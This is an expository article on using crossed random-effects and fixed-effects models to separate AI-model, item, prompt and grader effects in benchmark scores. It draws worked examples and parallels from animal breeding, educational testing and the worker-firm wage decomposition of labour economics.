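# Crossed random-effects models in AI evaluation: separating model, prompt and grader effects when few items are shared

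## What a crossed random-effects model does with a benchmark score

A crossed random-effects model is a statistical model for measurements that depend on several factors, where those factors occur in many different combinations. Animal breeders use one to separate a bull's genetic merit from the quality of the herds his daughters live in, and testing agencies use one to separate a pupil's ability from the strictness of the examiner. In AI evaluation, the measurement is a benchmark score. An AI model answers a set of questions or tasks (the items), and a person or another AI model grades the answers. The score depends on the AI model's ability, the difficulty of the items, the wording of the prompt and the strictness of the grader. The statistical model includes a term for each of these influences and estimates how much of the variation in scores each one accounts for.

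Suppose AI model A scores 71 out of 100 and AI model B scores 66. They answered partly different items, the evaluators used different prompts, and different AI judges graded the answers. How much of the five-point gap comes from the AI models?

AI models are often scored on partly different items. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems that grows over time. Its results table covers 72 models and 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of the cells are filled, because older models were tested on earlier sets of 713 or 880 problems. Newer models also tend to be more capable, so the missing results are not random.

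### The additive decomposition

The simplest statistical model adds the influences up. For a single answer:

score = μ + a(AI model) + b(item) + c(prompt) + g(grader) + interactions + residual

Here μ is the overall mean. Each letter after it is an effect, the number of points by which that AI model, item, prompt or grader moves a score above or below average. An easy item has a positive b, and a severe grader has a negative g.

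The gap between A's and B's scores is then the difference between the AI models' own effects, plus the differences between their items, prompts and graders, plus interactions and noise. Suppose A's items were 2 points easier on average, its prompt was worth 1 point more and its grader was 1.5 points more lenient. Ignoring interactions and noise, those advantages account for 4.5 points of A's 5-point lead, so A is better by half a point. If B had all three advantages instead, A is better by 9.5 points. The two scores are equally consistent with both explanations. To choose between them, an analyst needs other results that overlap with these, such as scores from AI models that took both sets of items or from graders that marked both sets of answers.

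An interaction is a departure from additivity. An AI model that has memorised a particular question does better on it than the model's general ability and the question's difficulty would predict, and this difference is an AI-model-by-item interaction. An AI grader that favours answers from its own model family produces an AI-model-by-grader interaction. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, shows on simulated data how to estimate such favouritism in the same fit that compares the AI models, and how to add terms for graders who are harsh on particular items. When AI model, item, prompt and grader all vary, there are eleven possible interactions, six of them between pairs, and most analyses include only a few. The residual contains the rest, along with the variation between repeated runs, since AI models usually generate their answers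 with some randomness.

Adding points works badly for pass-or-fail items, because a pass rate cannot go above 100%. The usual remedy is to add the effects on the logit scale, the logarithm of the odds of success. If P is the probability of a pass:

log[P / (1 − P)] = μ + a(AI model) + b(item) + c(prompt) + g(grader) + interactions

On this scale, the step from 66% to 71% is 0.23 logits, while the step from 93% to 98% is 1.31, more than five times as large. The formula needs no separate residual because, given the probability P of passing, a single pass-or-fail result has variance P(1 − P). With only AI-model and item effects, this is the Rasch model of educational testing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, another chapter of the same textbook, builds its treatment on this model.

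Two facets are crossed when levels of one occur with several levels of the other, as when several judges each mark the answers of several AI models. One facet is nested in another when each of its levels occurs with only one level of the other, as when every AI model has its own judge. Nesting is a property of the data, and Gao and Owen (2016), in *Estimation and Inference for Very Large Linear Mixed Effects Models*, define it by whether each row of the results table has an entry in just one column. Real evaluations often fall between full crossing and nesting, with many cells of the table empty.

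### Fixed effects, random effects and shrinkage

An analyst can treat an effect such as a(AI model) as fixed or random. A fixed effect is a free number, and the analyst assumes nothing about how such numbers are distributed. A random effect is a draw from a common distribution with mean zero, whose variance, called the variance component, the analyst estimates. The choice matters mainly when there is little data on the effect. Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, puts both treatments on one scale of variance. A fixed effect corresponds to an infinite variance, leaving the effect out corresponds to zero, and random effects allow everything in between.

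One analysis can include both fixed and random effects. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, gives a minimal example for experiments on AI models, with the experimental condition as a fixed effect and the session and item as crossed random effects.

The practical difference is shrinkage: random-effects estimates lie closer to the common mean than the raw averages do. The simplest case to derive is a balanced one. Let many AI models answer the same n items once each, under one prompt and one grader, and let D be the amount by which one AI model's average exceeds the average of them all. Item difficulty drops out of D, because everyone faced the same items. What remains is the AI model's own effect a, with variance σ²(m) across AI models, plus the average of n errors, each with variance σ²(e). (These errors include the AI-model-by-item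 interaction, which also changes from item to item.) Now estimate a by kD, for some multiplier k. The expected squared error of that estimate is:

(1 − k)² σ²(m) + k² σ²(e)/n

The first part is the cost of pulling in real differences, and the second is the cost of letting noise through. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best compromise:

k = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(e)/n]

Suppose the abilities of AI models have a standard deviation of 5 points and the error on a single item has a standard deviation of 40 points. Forty is realistic for items scored 0 or 100. At a 70% pass rate, their scores have a standard deviation of 46 points, and removing the part due to item difficulty lowers it. The shrinkage factor is then 25/(25 + 16), or 0.61, with 100 items and 25/(25 + 1.6), or 0.94, with 1,000 items.

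If A and B had been tested on the same 100 items with the same prompt and judge, the best estimate of the difference between them would be about 3 points rather than 5. Assuming normal distributions and known variances, B would still have about a one in four chance of being the better AI model. With 1,000 items, the estimate would be 4.7 points and that chance would be about one in 300.

In this balanced case every AI model has the same k, so shrinkage changes the distances between models but not their ranking. When some models have more data than others, shrinkage can also change the ranking. *That BLUP is a Good Thing* (Robinson, 1991) works through an example with nine milk yields from the daughters of four bulls in three herds (BLUP is best linear unbiased prediction, the breeders' name for this kind of estimate). The daughters of bulls A, B and C each yield 110 units, and the daughters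 of bull D in the same herds yield 100. With fixed effects, A, B and C are all estimated at exactly 10 units above D. With random effects, and a variance between bulls one tenth of the residual variance, A is estimated at 2.1 units above D and C at 2.4. The estimate for C is shrunk less because C has two daughters in the records and A has one.

With shrinkage, the errors average out to zero across all the bulls, or all the AI models, but the estimate for one that really is exceptional is biased toward the mean. Someone who cares about the average accuracy of a leaderboard may readily accept this bias, but there is more reason to object to it when deciding whether one new AI model has crossed a danger threshold.

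### The same factor as a reliability coefficient

In educational testing, the shrinkage factor k is called the reliability of a test, which is the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences between test takers. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, extends this idea to tests in which several facets vary at once. A G-study (for generalizability) estimates the variance components from one set of data. A D-study (for decision) then uses them to project how reliable scores would be under a different design, such as one with more items or fewer graders.

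Brennan, in *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module from 1992, shows both steps for people who write essays on several topics, with several raters marking each essay. The G-study gives a variance of 0.25 between people, 0.06 between topics and 0.02 between raters. The person-by-topic interaction is 0.15, the person-by-rater interaction 0.04, the topic-by-rater interaction zero, and the remainder 0.12. For a D-study with three topics and two raters, one divides each interaction by the number of conditions it averages over:

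0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09

The generalizability coefficient is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74. This is the formula for k again, with a longer list of errors.

That sum omits the variances between topics and between raters because everyone wrote on the same topics for the same raters, so a hard topic lowered all the scores alike. These variances count when the level of a score matters and not only its rank, and including them lowers Brennan's coefficient to 0.68. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, recommends this stricter coefficient for comparisons across studies that used different prompts. The comparison of A and B is of this kind. Their scores of 71 and 66 reflect the full differences between prompts and between judges, and reliability figures that omit those differences would make the comparison look more reliable than it is.

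A D-study also shows which kind of extra data would help. Doubling the number of topics in Brennan's example raises the coefficient from 0.74 to only 0.82, since the person-by-rater term stays where it was. For AI judges the same arithmetic sets a hard limit. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, every error term vanishes except the AI-model-by-judge interaction, so reliability can never exceed

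σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mj)]

where σ²(mj) is the variance of that interaction. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated this ceiling from 350,000 judgements, covering 14 AI models in three prompt configurations each. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversational questions that the judges scored from 0 to 5, the ceiling was 0.60 with a panel of nine judges in the calculation. It was 0.80 with only the six current judges, the other three having been chosen to probe how much judges can differ. When the judges compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time, the ceiling rose to 0.99. The limit is therefore real, but its height depends heavily on the scoring method and on which judges one is prepared to admit.

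Generalizability theory uses "fixed" in a slightly different sense from the one above. A facet is fixed when the evaluator would keep exactly the same levels in any repetition and doesn't want to generalize to others. If Brennan's three topics are the only ones of interest, the person-by-topic interaction counts as part of what the test measures rather than as error, and the coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88. Similarly, an evaluator using three AI judges can report how A does according to those three or according to any competent judge. The first claim has a higher reliability figure because it doesn't generalize beyond the three judges.

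### Which differences the data can settle

All of this assumes that the data can separate the effects. A quantity is identified if unlimited data from the same design would leave only one possible value for it. Collecting more data from that design doesn't help with an unidentified quantity, because two or more values would still fit equally well.

The incidence graph of AI models and items shows which differences between AI models are identified. It has a dot for every AI model and every item, and a line joins an AI model to an item whenever that pair has a score. The graph is connected if one can get from any dot to any other along the lines. In an additive decomposition with fixed effects, differences between AI models are identified if the graph is connected, but differences between AI models in separate pieces of the graph are not.

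Write the expected score of AI model m on item i as a(m) + b(i), with the overall mean absorbed into b. Unlimited data would reveal this sum for every pair that is joined in the graph. If A and B both took item 1, subtracting their expected scores on it cancels b(1) and leaves a(A) − a(B). If they share no item, but A and a third AI model C both took item 1 while C and B both took item 2, then subtracting twice and adding gives:

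[a(A) + b(1)] − [a(C) + b(1)] + [a(C) + b(2)] − [a(B) + b(2)] = a(A) − a(B)

C and both items cancel out. The same happens along a path of any length, because every AI model and item in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. So a path from A to B is enough to identify their difference.

Now suppose the graph falls into two disconnected pieces, with A in one and B in the other. We can add any number c to the effect of every AI model in A's piece and subtract c from the effect of every item in that piece without changing any expected score, because each score in the piece includes one AI model's effect plus one item's effect. But this changes the difference between A and B by c. Since c can be any number, no amount of data from this design can determine that difference.

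In *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data*, Jochmans and Weidner (2016) prove the general result, which allows for other explanatory variables in the equation. They require a separate zero point for each piece of a disconnected graph, and note that economists usually keep only the largest piece.

Two limits on the proof matter for AI evaluation. It assumes that the errors average zero for every pair in the graph, so the pairs can't have been chosen for how well they would turn out. It also covers only two kinds of effect. Once graders are added, a path through shared items is no longer enough to separate the effects. If every AI model has its own judge, adding c to an AI model's effect and subtracting c from its judge's effect leaves every expected score unchanged, however many items the AI models share.

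Random-effects software will estimate the difference between AI models A and B even when no chain of shared items connects them, because the statistical model assumes that all the AI models come from one distribution and all the items from another. The estimate relies on that assumption in place of the missing data, and it will be biased if the strong AI models were given the hard items.

### Connected, separable, precise

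Comparisons between particular AI models depend partly on whether the design is connected. Anyone can check for connectedness before seeing any scores, because it depends only on which models, prompts and graders appeared together.

Even in a connected design, it can be impossible to estimate the variance components separately. If each AI model answers each item once and a single judge marks each answer once, only the sum of the AI-model-by-item interaction variance and the run-to-run noise variance can be estimated. Repeated runs separate the two, provided the repeats are genuine. Anand collected three runs of each judgement for this reason, but found at first that the service relaying the requests had returned a stored copy in 99.8% of the repeat cells, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. In the extreme case, where every AI model took one item and every item went to one AI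 model, the variances of ability, difficulty and noise cannot be separated at all. A design can also be disconnected and still give good variance estimates. Two large groups of AI models with no items in common can show how widely abilities and difficulties vary within each group, but they give no information about which group is better.

A variance component estimated from only a few levels can be identified and still be too imprecise to be much use. In Kishore's simulated example, 7,200 ratings by three AI judges give an estimate of 0.077 for the variance in severity between judges, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.1. More ratings would barely narrow the interval, because there would still be only three judges. Gelman makes the same point about a factor with two levels, where plentiful data give good estimates of those two effects but reveal little about others from the same population.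 Lin suggests a minimum of about 20 AI models for stable variance estimates, and advises treating comparisons among fewer than five as descriptions of those models only.

This uncertainty makes the amount of shrinkage uncertain too. In the example with 100 items, a standard deviation of 5 points between AI models gave a shrinkage factor of 0.61. If the data were equally compatible with a standard deviation of 3 or 8 points, the factor could be 0.36 or 0.80, and the five-point gap between A and B would shrink to 1.8 or 4 points.

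Fixed effects avoid that problem but can be imprecise if only a few links connect parts of the graph. Jochmans and Weidner examined records of primary-school pupils in North Carolina, linking two teachers if they taught the same pupil. Of 12,057 teachers, 11,945 belonged to one connected piece, so nearly all comparisons between teachers were identified. But the links were so sparse that the usual large-sample formula gave standard errors about 40% too small on average.

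## Two groups of AI models with few or no shared items: an example worked by hand

Suppose ten older AI models take 100 older items, and ten newer AI models take 100 newer items. The newer AI models are 2 units stronger on average and the newer items are 2 units harder, so both groups get the same average score. Something like this can happen when evaluators replace a benchmark that has become too easy.

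Ability, item difficulty and the error on a single score each have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The analyst knows these three standard deviations but not the two gaps. Every AI model answers each of its items once, under one prompt and one grader, and the scale has no upper or lower limit, so effects add. Suppose also that every average equals its expected value. The numbers in this example come from arithmetic on these assumptions, not from a published study.

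Write G for the model gap (how much stronger the newer AI models are), H for the item gap (how much harder the newer items are) and S for the newer group's average score minus the older group's. Then:

S = G − H + noise

In truth G and H are both 2, and S is 0. The analyst sees only S.

### No shared items

A fixed-effects model cannot determine the gaps, because the incidence graph has two separate pieces. Gaps of 2 and 2 fit the scores exactly as well as gaps of 0 and 0, or 50 and 50. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a manual page for a program that analyses ratings, warns that the program still prints a solution in this situation, but that it is only one of infinitely many equally likely ones.

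Random effects do give an answer, by assuming one distribution for all twenty AI models and another for all 200 items. Under that assumption, G is the difference between two averages of ten draws each, so its expected value is zero and its variance is 2σ²(m)/10, or 0.2. In the same way H has variance 2σ²(i)/100, or 0.02, where σ²(i) is the variance of item difficulty. The noise in S has variance 2σ²(e)/1,000, or 0.002, because each group has 1,000 scores. Now estimate G by kS, for some multiplier k. The expected squared error is:

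(1 − k)² × 0.2 + k² × (0.02 + 0.002)

This is the same trade-off that gave the shrinkage factor, and it has the same kind of solution. The factors of 2 cancel, leaving:

k = [σ²(m)/10] / [σ²(m)/10 + σ²(i)/100 + σ²(e)/1,000] = 0.1/0.111 = 0.90

So the analysis attributes 90% of any gap in average scores to the AI models, 9% to the items and 1% to noise. These shares depend only on the numbers of AI models and items and on the assumed variances, not on any comparison between the two groups. With 100 AI models and ten items in each group, the analysis would attribute 9% to the AI models and 90% to the items.

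Since S is zero here, the estimates of G and H are both zero. The reported standard deviation for G is only 0.14, which gives a 95% interval from −0.28 to 0.28, although the true value is 2. More items would narrow the interval around the same wrong estimate, to 0.03 either side with 10,000 items in each group. If the newer items had been 2 units harder but the AI models had not improved, S would be −2 and the estimate would put the newer AI models 1.8 units below the older ones.

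The calculation is correct, but it relies on the assumption that neither the AI models nor the items changed systematically between the two groups. Animal breeders state this assumption explicitly because their herds often share few ancestors. Tarrés, Fina and Piedrafita (2010) explain in *Connectedness among herds of beef cattle bred under natural service* that disconnected records give unbiased predictions of genetic merit if the animals at the start of record-keeping were distributed randomly and identically across the population. If some herds began with better stock, the analysis underestimates the genetic differences between herds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) make the corresponding point about leaderboards of AI agents in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, where they argue that priors cannot substitute for links between the groups.

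Winsteps' *Nested facet designs* describes what an analyst can do when the data are already collected and nothing links the groups. In its example, each candidate writes on one of seven essay prompts. If Mary scores higher than George, she may be more able or her prompt may have been easier. If the candidates got their prompts at random, the analyst can set the average ability of each group to be equal. If the prompts were meant to be equally hard, the analyst can set their difficulties to be equal. But if the candidates chose their own prompts, weaker candidates may have picked "My day at the zoo" and stronger ones Einstein's theory of relativity, so the analyst needs information from outside the data. For example, experts could match essays on different prompts that show the same ability.

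Winsteps recommends trying both assumptions to see how much the results differ. This is generally good advice, but it would give no warning in the two-group example. Because the average scores are equal, assuming equal items gives a model gap of zero, and assuming equal AI models gives an item gap of zero.

### One linking model, then nine

Now add a twenty-first AI model that takes all 200 items. On average it scores 2 units lower on the newer items than on the older ones. Its own ability cancels out of that difference, so with fixed effects the estimate of H is 2. The variance is 1/100 + 1/100, or 0.02, and the standard error is 0.14. Since S is zero, the estimate of G is also 2. (This relies on exogenous mobility: the errors in the linking model's scores must have nothing to do with why it took both sets.)

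With random effects, the estimate of H combines the linking model's scores with the two assumptions that produced the zeros, weighting each of the three by its precision, which is one divided by its variance.

| What bears on the item gap H | Value of H | Variance | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The linking model's scores | 2 | 0.02 | 50 |
| The assumption that all items come from one distribution | 0 | 0.02 | 50 |
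| The equal group averages, plus the assumption that all AI models come from one distribution | 0 | 0.202 | 4.95 |

The last variance is the 0.2 for the model gap plus the 0.002 for noise. The estimate is the weighted average:

(50 × 2 + 50 × 0 + 4.95 × 0) / (50 + 50 + 4.95) = 100/104.95 = 0.95

As a check, the upward and downward pulls should be equal at that value. The upward pull is 50 × (2 − 0.953) ≈ 52.4, and the downward pull is 54.95 × 0.953 ≈ 52.4.

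So the random-effects estimate is less than half the true gap, even though the design is now connected and the linking model's scores imply the correct gap. The 95% interval runs from 0.76 to 1.14. With nine linking models, the first precision rises from 50 to 450 and the estimate becomes 900/504.95, or 1.78. Its interval, from 1.69 to 1.87, still excludes the true gap of 2. The estimate would reach 1.9 only with 21 linking models.

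Adding items doesn't solve the problem. Doubling the number of items would double the precision of both the linking model's scores and the assumption about items, so with one linking model and fixed variances the estimate can never rise above 1. Estimating the variances helps a little. The maximum likelihood estimate of the variance of item difficulty would be about 1.35, because the linking model's scores are evidence that items differ more than the analyst thought, and the estimated gap would rise to about 1.1.

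Why do nine linking models do so much better than one? Lockwood and McCaffrey (2007), in *Controlling for individual heterogeneity in longitudinal models, with applications to student achievement*, call the mechanism "bias compression". They consider students who each have T test scores, and an analyst who treats the students' own levels as random effects even though better students tend to get certain teachers. The resulting bias contains the factor

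σ²(e) / [σ²(e) + Tσ²(s)]

where σ²(s) is the variance between students. With five scores per student and typical correlations between them, this factor is only 5% to 8%. The same expression works in the two-group example, with items in place of students and the number of linking models in place of T. It equals 1/2 for one linking model and 1/10 for nine, which accounts for errors of 1 and 0.2 in a gap of 2. The assumption about AI models adds the small remainder. The other twenty AI models don't count towards T, however many scores they have, because each of them saw only one set of items.

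Abowd and McKinney (2023), in *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research*, simulated the same problem with workers and firms, where pay depends on both. Without sorting, six years of data gave estimated firm effects with a standard deviation of 0.249, against a true value of 0.25. When the correlation between worker and firm effects was 0.8, the standard deviation rose to 0.434 for the estimated firm effects and fell to 0.092 for the estimated worker effects, whose true value was 0.26. With 24 years of data, these estimates moved closer to the true values, at 0.349 and 0.177. Abowd and McKinney conclude that random effects are worth considering when the correlation is below 0.4. In the two-group example, the correlation between ability and difficulty is 0.5 before any linking models are added, which is above that threshold.

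Sorting can also make a gap look too large. Pardo, Legarra and colleagues (2024), in *On the ability of the LR method to detect bias*, simulated three cattle herds, with the best animals in the best-managed herd and the worst in the worst-managed. The true herd effects were 2, 1 and 0. When each herd bred its own bulls, the estimates were 3.41, 1.64 and 0. When the herds shared bulls, they were 2.51, 1.25 and 0. Shrinkage understated the genetic differences, and the fixed herd effects absorbed the rest. In the two-group example, by contrast, the strong AI models were given the hard items, so the true gaps offset each other in the scores and both estimated gaps are too small.

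### Giving each group its own mean

To fix this, the analyst stops assuming that the groups have the same average and estimates separate means, as free parameters, for the older and newer items and for the older and newer AI models. The individual effects are still random, but each one shrinks towards the mean of its own group. This is a simple correlated random-effects model, in which the distribution of an effect can depend on which items or AI models it was observed with.

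Fitting a free mean for each item group removes the second row of the precision table, and fitting one for each AI-model group removes the third. The estimates of the item gap are then as follows.

| Linking models | One common mean | Free item-group means only | Free AI-model-group means only | Both free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no answer |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.82 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 1.78 | 1.98 | 1.80 | 2.00 |

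Most of the effect comes from freeing the item means, because with 100 items in each group, the assumption about their average is strong. With both sets of means free and no linking model, the analysis again gives no estimate, which is the correct result for that design.

Eggen and Verhelst (2011), in *Item calibration in incomplete testing designs*, ran nearly the same experiment with simulated students. They drew 1,000 students from an ability distribution with mean −1 and 1,000 from one with mean +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The weaker group took items 1 to 6 and the stronger group took items 4 to 9, so three items linked the groups. A standard analysis with one ability distribution for all students made the range of item difficulties too narrow. It estimated the easiest item's difficulty at −1.52 instead of −2.0 and the hardest item's at 1.48 instead of 2.0. It estimated both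 items 3 and 7 at 0.05, although their true difficulties were −0.5 and 0.5. With a separate distribution for each group, the estimates for the easiest and hardest items were −1.98 and 2.00.

The cause might be that the common distribution had the wrong shape, and not that the students took different items. A simulation in dexter (2022), a software project for analysing tests, separated the two explanations using 15,000 people from three groups of different ability. When each person took 30 items at random from a bank of 200, an analysis that wrongly assumed a single normal distribution showed no visible bias in the item difficulties. When the weaker groups got easier items, the same analysis produced "quite extreme bias". Including each person's group in the analysis removed this bias.

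Breeders have long used the same repair, which they call "genetic groups". An animal with unknown parents would normally count as a descendant of a single founding population. Genetic groups divide that population into parts with different means, for example one for imported stock. Wolak and Reid (2016), in *Accounting for genetic differences among unknown parents in microevolutionary studies*, urge ecologists to adopt the method, since immigrants to a wild population usually have unknown parents and may differ genetically from the residents.

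If the two groups were random samples from the same distributions, the common-mean analysis with one linking model would have a typical error of 0.10, against 0.14 with both sets of means free, so an evaluator who assigned items to AI models at random should keep the common mean. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026), in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*, note that the distribution in a correlated random-effects model can be read as a Bayesian prior. On that reading, the choice between common and free means is a judgement about how the groups were formed, which an evaluator will often know before seeing any scores.

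The analyst also has to know which groups to free. Abowd and McKinney show that the standard method cannot estimate the correlation between ability and difficulty. If every worker effect had the same correlation with every firm effect, that correlation would have to approach zero as the number of workers grew, or the covariance matrix would be impossible. Sorting appears only in which pairs were observed, so the analyst has to describe it, for example through release dates.

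In a multistage test, everyone takes the same opening items, and those who do well go on to harder ones. This kind of sorting needs no correction. Eggen and Verhelst show that assuming a common distribution is justified here because the assignment depends only on scores included in the analysis. An evaluator could use this by giving all AI models a common first set of items and keeping those scores in the data. The same justification does not apply when models are sorted by a developer's private results or by reputation.

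### When the linking model is unusual

So far the linking model has been equally good at both sets of items, relative to other AI models. A real one may have seen the older items in training, or its developers may have tuned it for tasks like the newer ones. Suppose each AI model has an extra effect on the older items and another on the newer items, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. This is a model-by-group interaction. The linking model's difference between the two sets now has variance

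0.02 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.52

and the standard error rises from 0.14 to 0.72. The 95% interval for the item gap runs from about 0.6 to 3.4. More items would hardly help, since the standard error cannot fall below 0.71. Nine linking models bring it down to √(0.52/9), or 0.24.

With a single linking model, the analyst can't tell that this has happened. The interaction shifts all of the model's scores on the older items by the same amount, exactly as easier items would, so if the analyst leaves the interaction out, the software reports a standard error of 0.14. With nine linking models, the analyst could see the problem, because their nine differences would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.72, while noise alone would give 0.14. A connected graph can thus depend on a single AI model whose peculiarities directly affect every comparison between the groups. In a chain of benchmarks, such as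 the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, these errors can accumulate from link to link.

Free group means matter more when the analysis includes the interaction. With one common mean for all AI models and one for all items, the analysis correctly gives the linking model less weight, but the assumption about items keeps its full precision of 50. The estimated item gap then falls from 0.95 to 0.07 with one linking model, and from 1.78 to 0.49 with nine, so modelling the interaction properly but overlooking the sorting gives an estimate further from the truth than overlooking both.

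A better design would spread the overlap across many AI models. Instead of one linking model taking all 200 items, the ten newer AI models would each take the same ten older items. That requires 100 extra scores, half as many as the linking model needed. With fixed effects and no interaction, the standard error of the item gap is again 0.14. With the interaction, it is 0.26 instead of 0.72, because the peculiarities of ten AI models partly average out. Winsteps also advises starting the analysis while data collection is still under way, when a few more test runs can supply a missing link.

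## Workers and firms: where the mobility assumption comes from

Economists face the same problem with wage data. Bonhomme and colleagues report that differences between firms account for 30% to 50% of the variance of log wages in the United States and continental Europe. A firm's average wage can be high because it pays everyone well, or because it employs people who would earn well anywhere. Economists cannot separate these explanations using the average alone, just as evaluators cannot tell from a benchmark's average score whether the AI models are able or the items are easy.

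Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, separated them by following workers from one employer to the next, in records of over a million French workers and more than 500,000 firms. If firm j employs worker i in year t, their decomposition is:

log wage(i,t) = α(i) + ψ(j) + u(i,t)

The worker effect α covers everything lasting about a person that affects pay in any job. The firm effect ψ is the premium the firm pays to anyone it employs, and u is the error. Analysts usually add terms for experience and other recorded characteristics. Because wages are in logs, a premium of 0.10 means about 10% more pay. Economists call this the AKM decomposition, after Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis, and have also applied it to pupils and teachers, patients and regions, and firms and banks.

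### How job changers identify firm premiums

A worker's own effect is the same before and after a job change, so it cancels out of the change in pay, leaving the difference between the two firms' premiums plus error. The table below gives invented log wages, without error, for four workers at five firms.

| Worker | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Firm 4 | Firm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3.00 | 3.10 | | | |
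| Ben | | 2.70 | 2.65 | | |
| Carl | | | 3.20 | | |
| Dora | | | | 2.90 | 3.10 |

Ana's move shows that firm 2 pays 0.10 more than firm 1, and Ben's shows that firm 3 pays 0.05 less than firm 2. Nobody has worked at both firm 1 and firm 3, but adding the two changes puts firm 3's premium 0.05 above firm 1's. With firm 1's premium set to zero, the worker effects are 3.00 for Ana, 2.60 for Ben and 3.15 for Carl. Firm 1 has the highest average wage of the three firms but the lowest premium.

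Dora's move shows that firm 5 pays 0.20 more than firm 4, but nothing relates those two firms to the other three. Abowd, Creecy and Kramarz published a simple algorithm for finding connected sets in 2002:

1. Start with any worker.
2. Add every firm that has employed a worker in the set.
3. Add every worker who has been at a firm in the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set stops growing.

Economists usually keep the largest set. To find it, the algorithm starts again from a worker who is not yet in a set, and repeats this until every worker is in one. Starting from Ana, it adds firms 1 and 2, then Ben, then firm 3, then Carl, and stops. Starting from Dora, it adds firms 4 and 5.

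In practice the largest set often contains nearly all workers and firms. In 24 years of records from Wyoming, South Dakota and Montana, Abowd and McKinney found 99.6% of workers and 95.7% of firms in it. The firms left out are typically small.

With millions of effects to estimate, a common routine alternates between workers and firms. It starts with provisional firm premiums and estimates each worker's effect as the average of that worker's wages after subtracting the premiums. It then updates each firm's premium to the average of the wages the firm pays after subtracting the worker effects. Repeating these two steps until the values stop changing gives the least-squares estimates.

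### Additivity and exogenous mobility

The AKM decomposition rests on two assumptions. The first, additivity, is that the difference between two firms' premiums is the same for every worker and in every year. If firm 2 pays Ana 10% more than firm 1 would, it also pays Carl 10% more.

Firm premiums are unlikely to be exactly the same for all workers. Bonhomme and colleagues cite studies in which they differ between men and women or between racial groups. Sant'Anna (2024), in *Gender Differences in Comparative Advantage Matches*, sorted Brazilian workers and firms into a limited number of types and estimated how well each type of worker did at each type of firm. Removing the interactions between worker and firm types in a simulation narrowed the gender gap in log hourly wages from 0.24 to 0.20.

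Exogenous mobility concerns the error. For every worker i and year t:

E[ u(i,t) | all worker effects, all firm effects, every worker's complete job history ] = 0

A fixed-effects model allows the worker and firm effects to influence who works where. Able workers may seek out high-paying firms, and high-paying firms may hire only able workers. As Abowd and colleagues write, "Except for the residual, all components may be correlated in an arbitrary fashion." The model can therefore handle sorting, provided that some workers still move between the high-paying firms and the rest. An ordinary random-effects model requires the further assumption that the effects are unrelated to who works where. The errors in the two-group example occurred because that assumption was false.

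Exogenous mobility rules out moves that depend on the error. Suppose Ana's pay at firm 1 was 0.08 below its usual level in her last year, and she left for that reason. Her raise of 0.10 then overstates the difference between the firms, which is really 0.02. The same thing happens if workers move to firms that suit them unusually well. The additive model has no term for that fit, so it ends up in the error, which is then related to the move.

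A common check compares moves in opposite directions. If only premiums matter, workers who move from low-paying to high-paying firms should gain about as much as workers moving the other way lose. If people mostly moved to firms that suited them, both groups would tend to gain. Card, Heining and Kline made this comparison with German data in 2013. They concluded that additivity was a good approximation, and they did not find the dip in pay before moves that bad years like Ana's would produce.

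Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa found less favourable evidence in 2019, when they fitted a more flexible statistical model to Swedish data. An additive decomposition approximated the variance of log wages reasonably well, but they found interactions between workers and firms, lasting effects of previous employers, and failures of exogenous mobility.

### Limited mobility bias

Even when both assumptions hold, the estimated effects are noisy, because each comparison between firms depends on the workers who moved between them. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 0.15 and each mover contributes one wage from each firm. With a single mover, the estimated difference between two firms has a standard error of 0.15 × √2, or 0.21, which is twice the premium in Ana's case. With 25 movers, the standard error is 0.04.

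This noise does not average out when the analyst calculates variances. Let e be the error in a firm's estimated premium. For a worker who never leaves the firm, the estimated worker effect is the worker's average wage minus the estimated premium, so it contains −e. Ignoring the noise in the worker's own average wage, and assuming that e is unrelated to the true effects:

estimated firm variance = true firm variance + Var(e)

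estimated covariance = true covariance − Var(e)

If the true firm variance is 0.05, the worker variance 0.25, their covariance 0.02 and the error variance 0.06, the total variance of log wages is 0.40, since the covariance counts twice. If Var(e) is 0.03, the analyst will estimate a firm variance of 0.08, a worker variance of 0.28 and a covariance of −0.01. With the error variance, these still add up to 0.40, so checking the total would not reveal the bias. But the firms' estimated share of the variance is 20% instead of 12.5%, and high-earning workers appear more likely to work at low-paying firms.

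*High wage workers and low wage firms* (Andrews, Gill and colleagues, 2008) derives formulas for this bias and shows that it grows as movers become fewer. It also shows that the bias affects any fixed-effects decomposition with two or more kinds of effect. Doubling the number of firms and workers leaves the bias about the same if the number of movers per firm doesn't change.

The same four economists showed the effect directly with German social security records in *High wage workers match with high wage firms* (2012). They drew a random 10% of workers, estimated the correlation between worker and firm effects, and repeated this with 20%, 50% and all of the workers. Random sampling leaves fewer movers but doesn't change how the labour market sorts people. Yet in three German regions the correlation was low or negative in the small samples and clearly positive in the large ones. Each sample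 had its own largest connected set, so the firms differed somewhat between samples. To avoid this, Bonhomme and colleagues recommend starting from a group of large, well-connected firms and removing movers at random within each firm.

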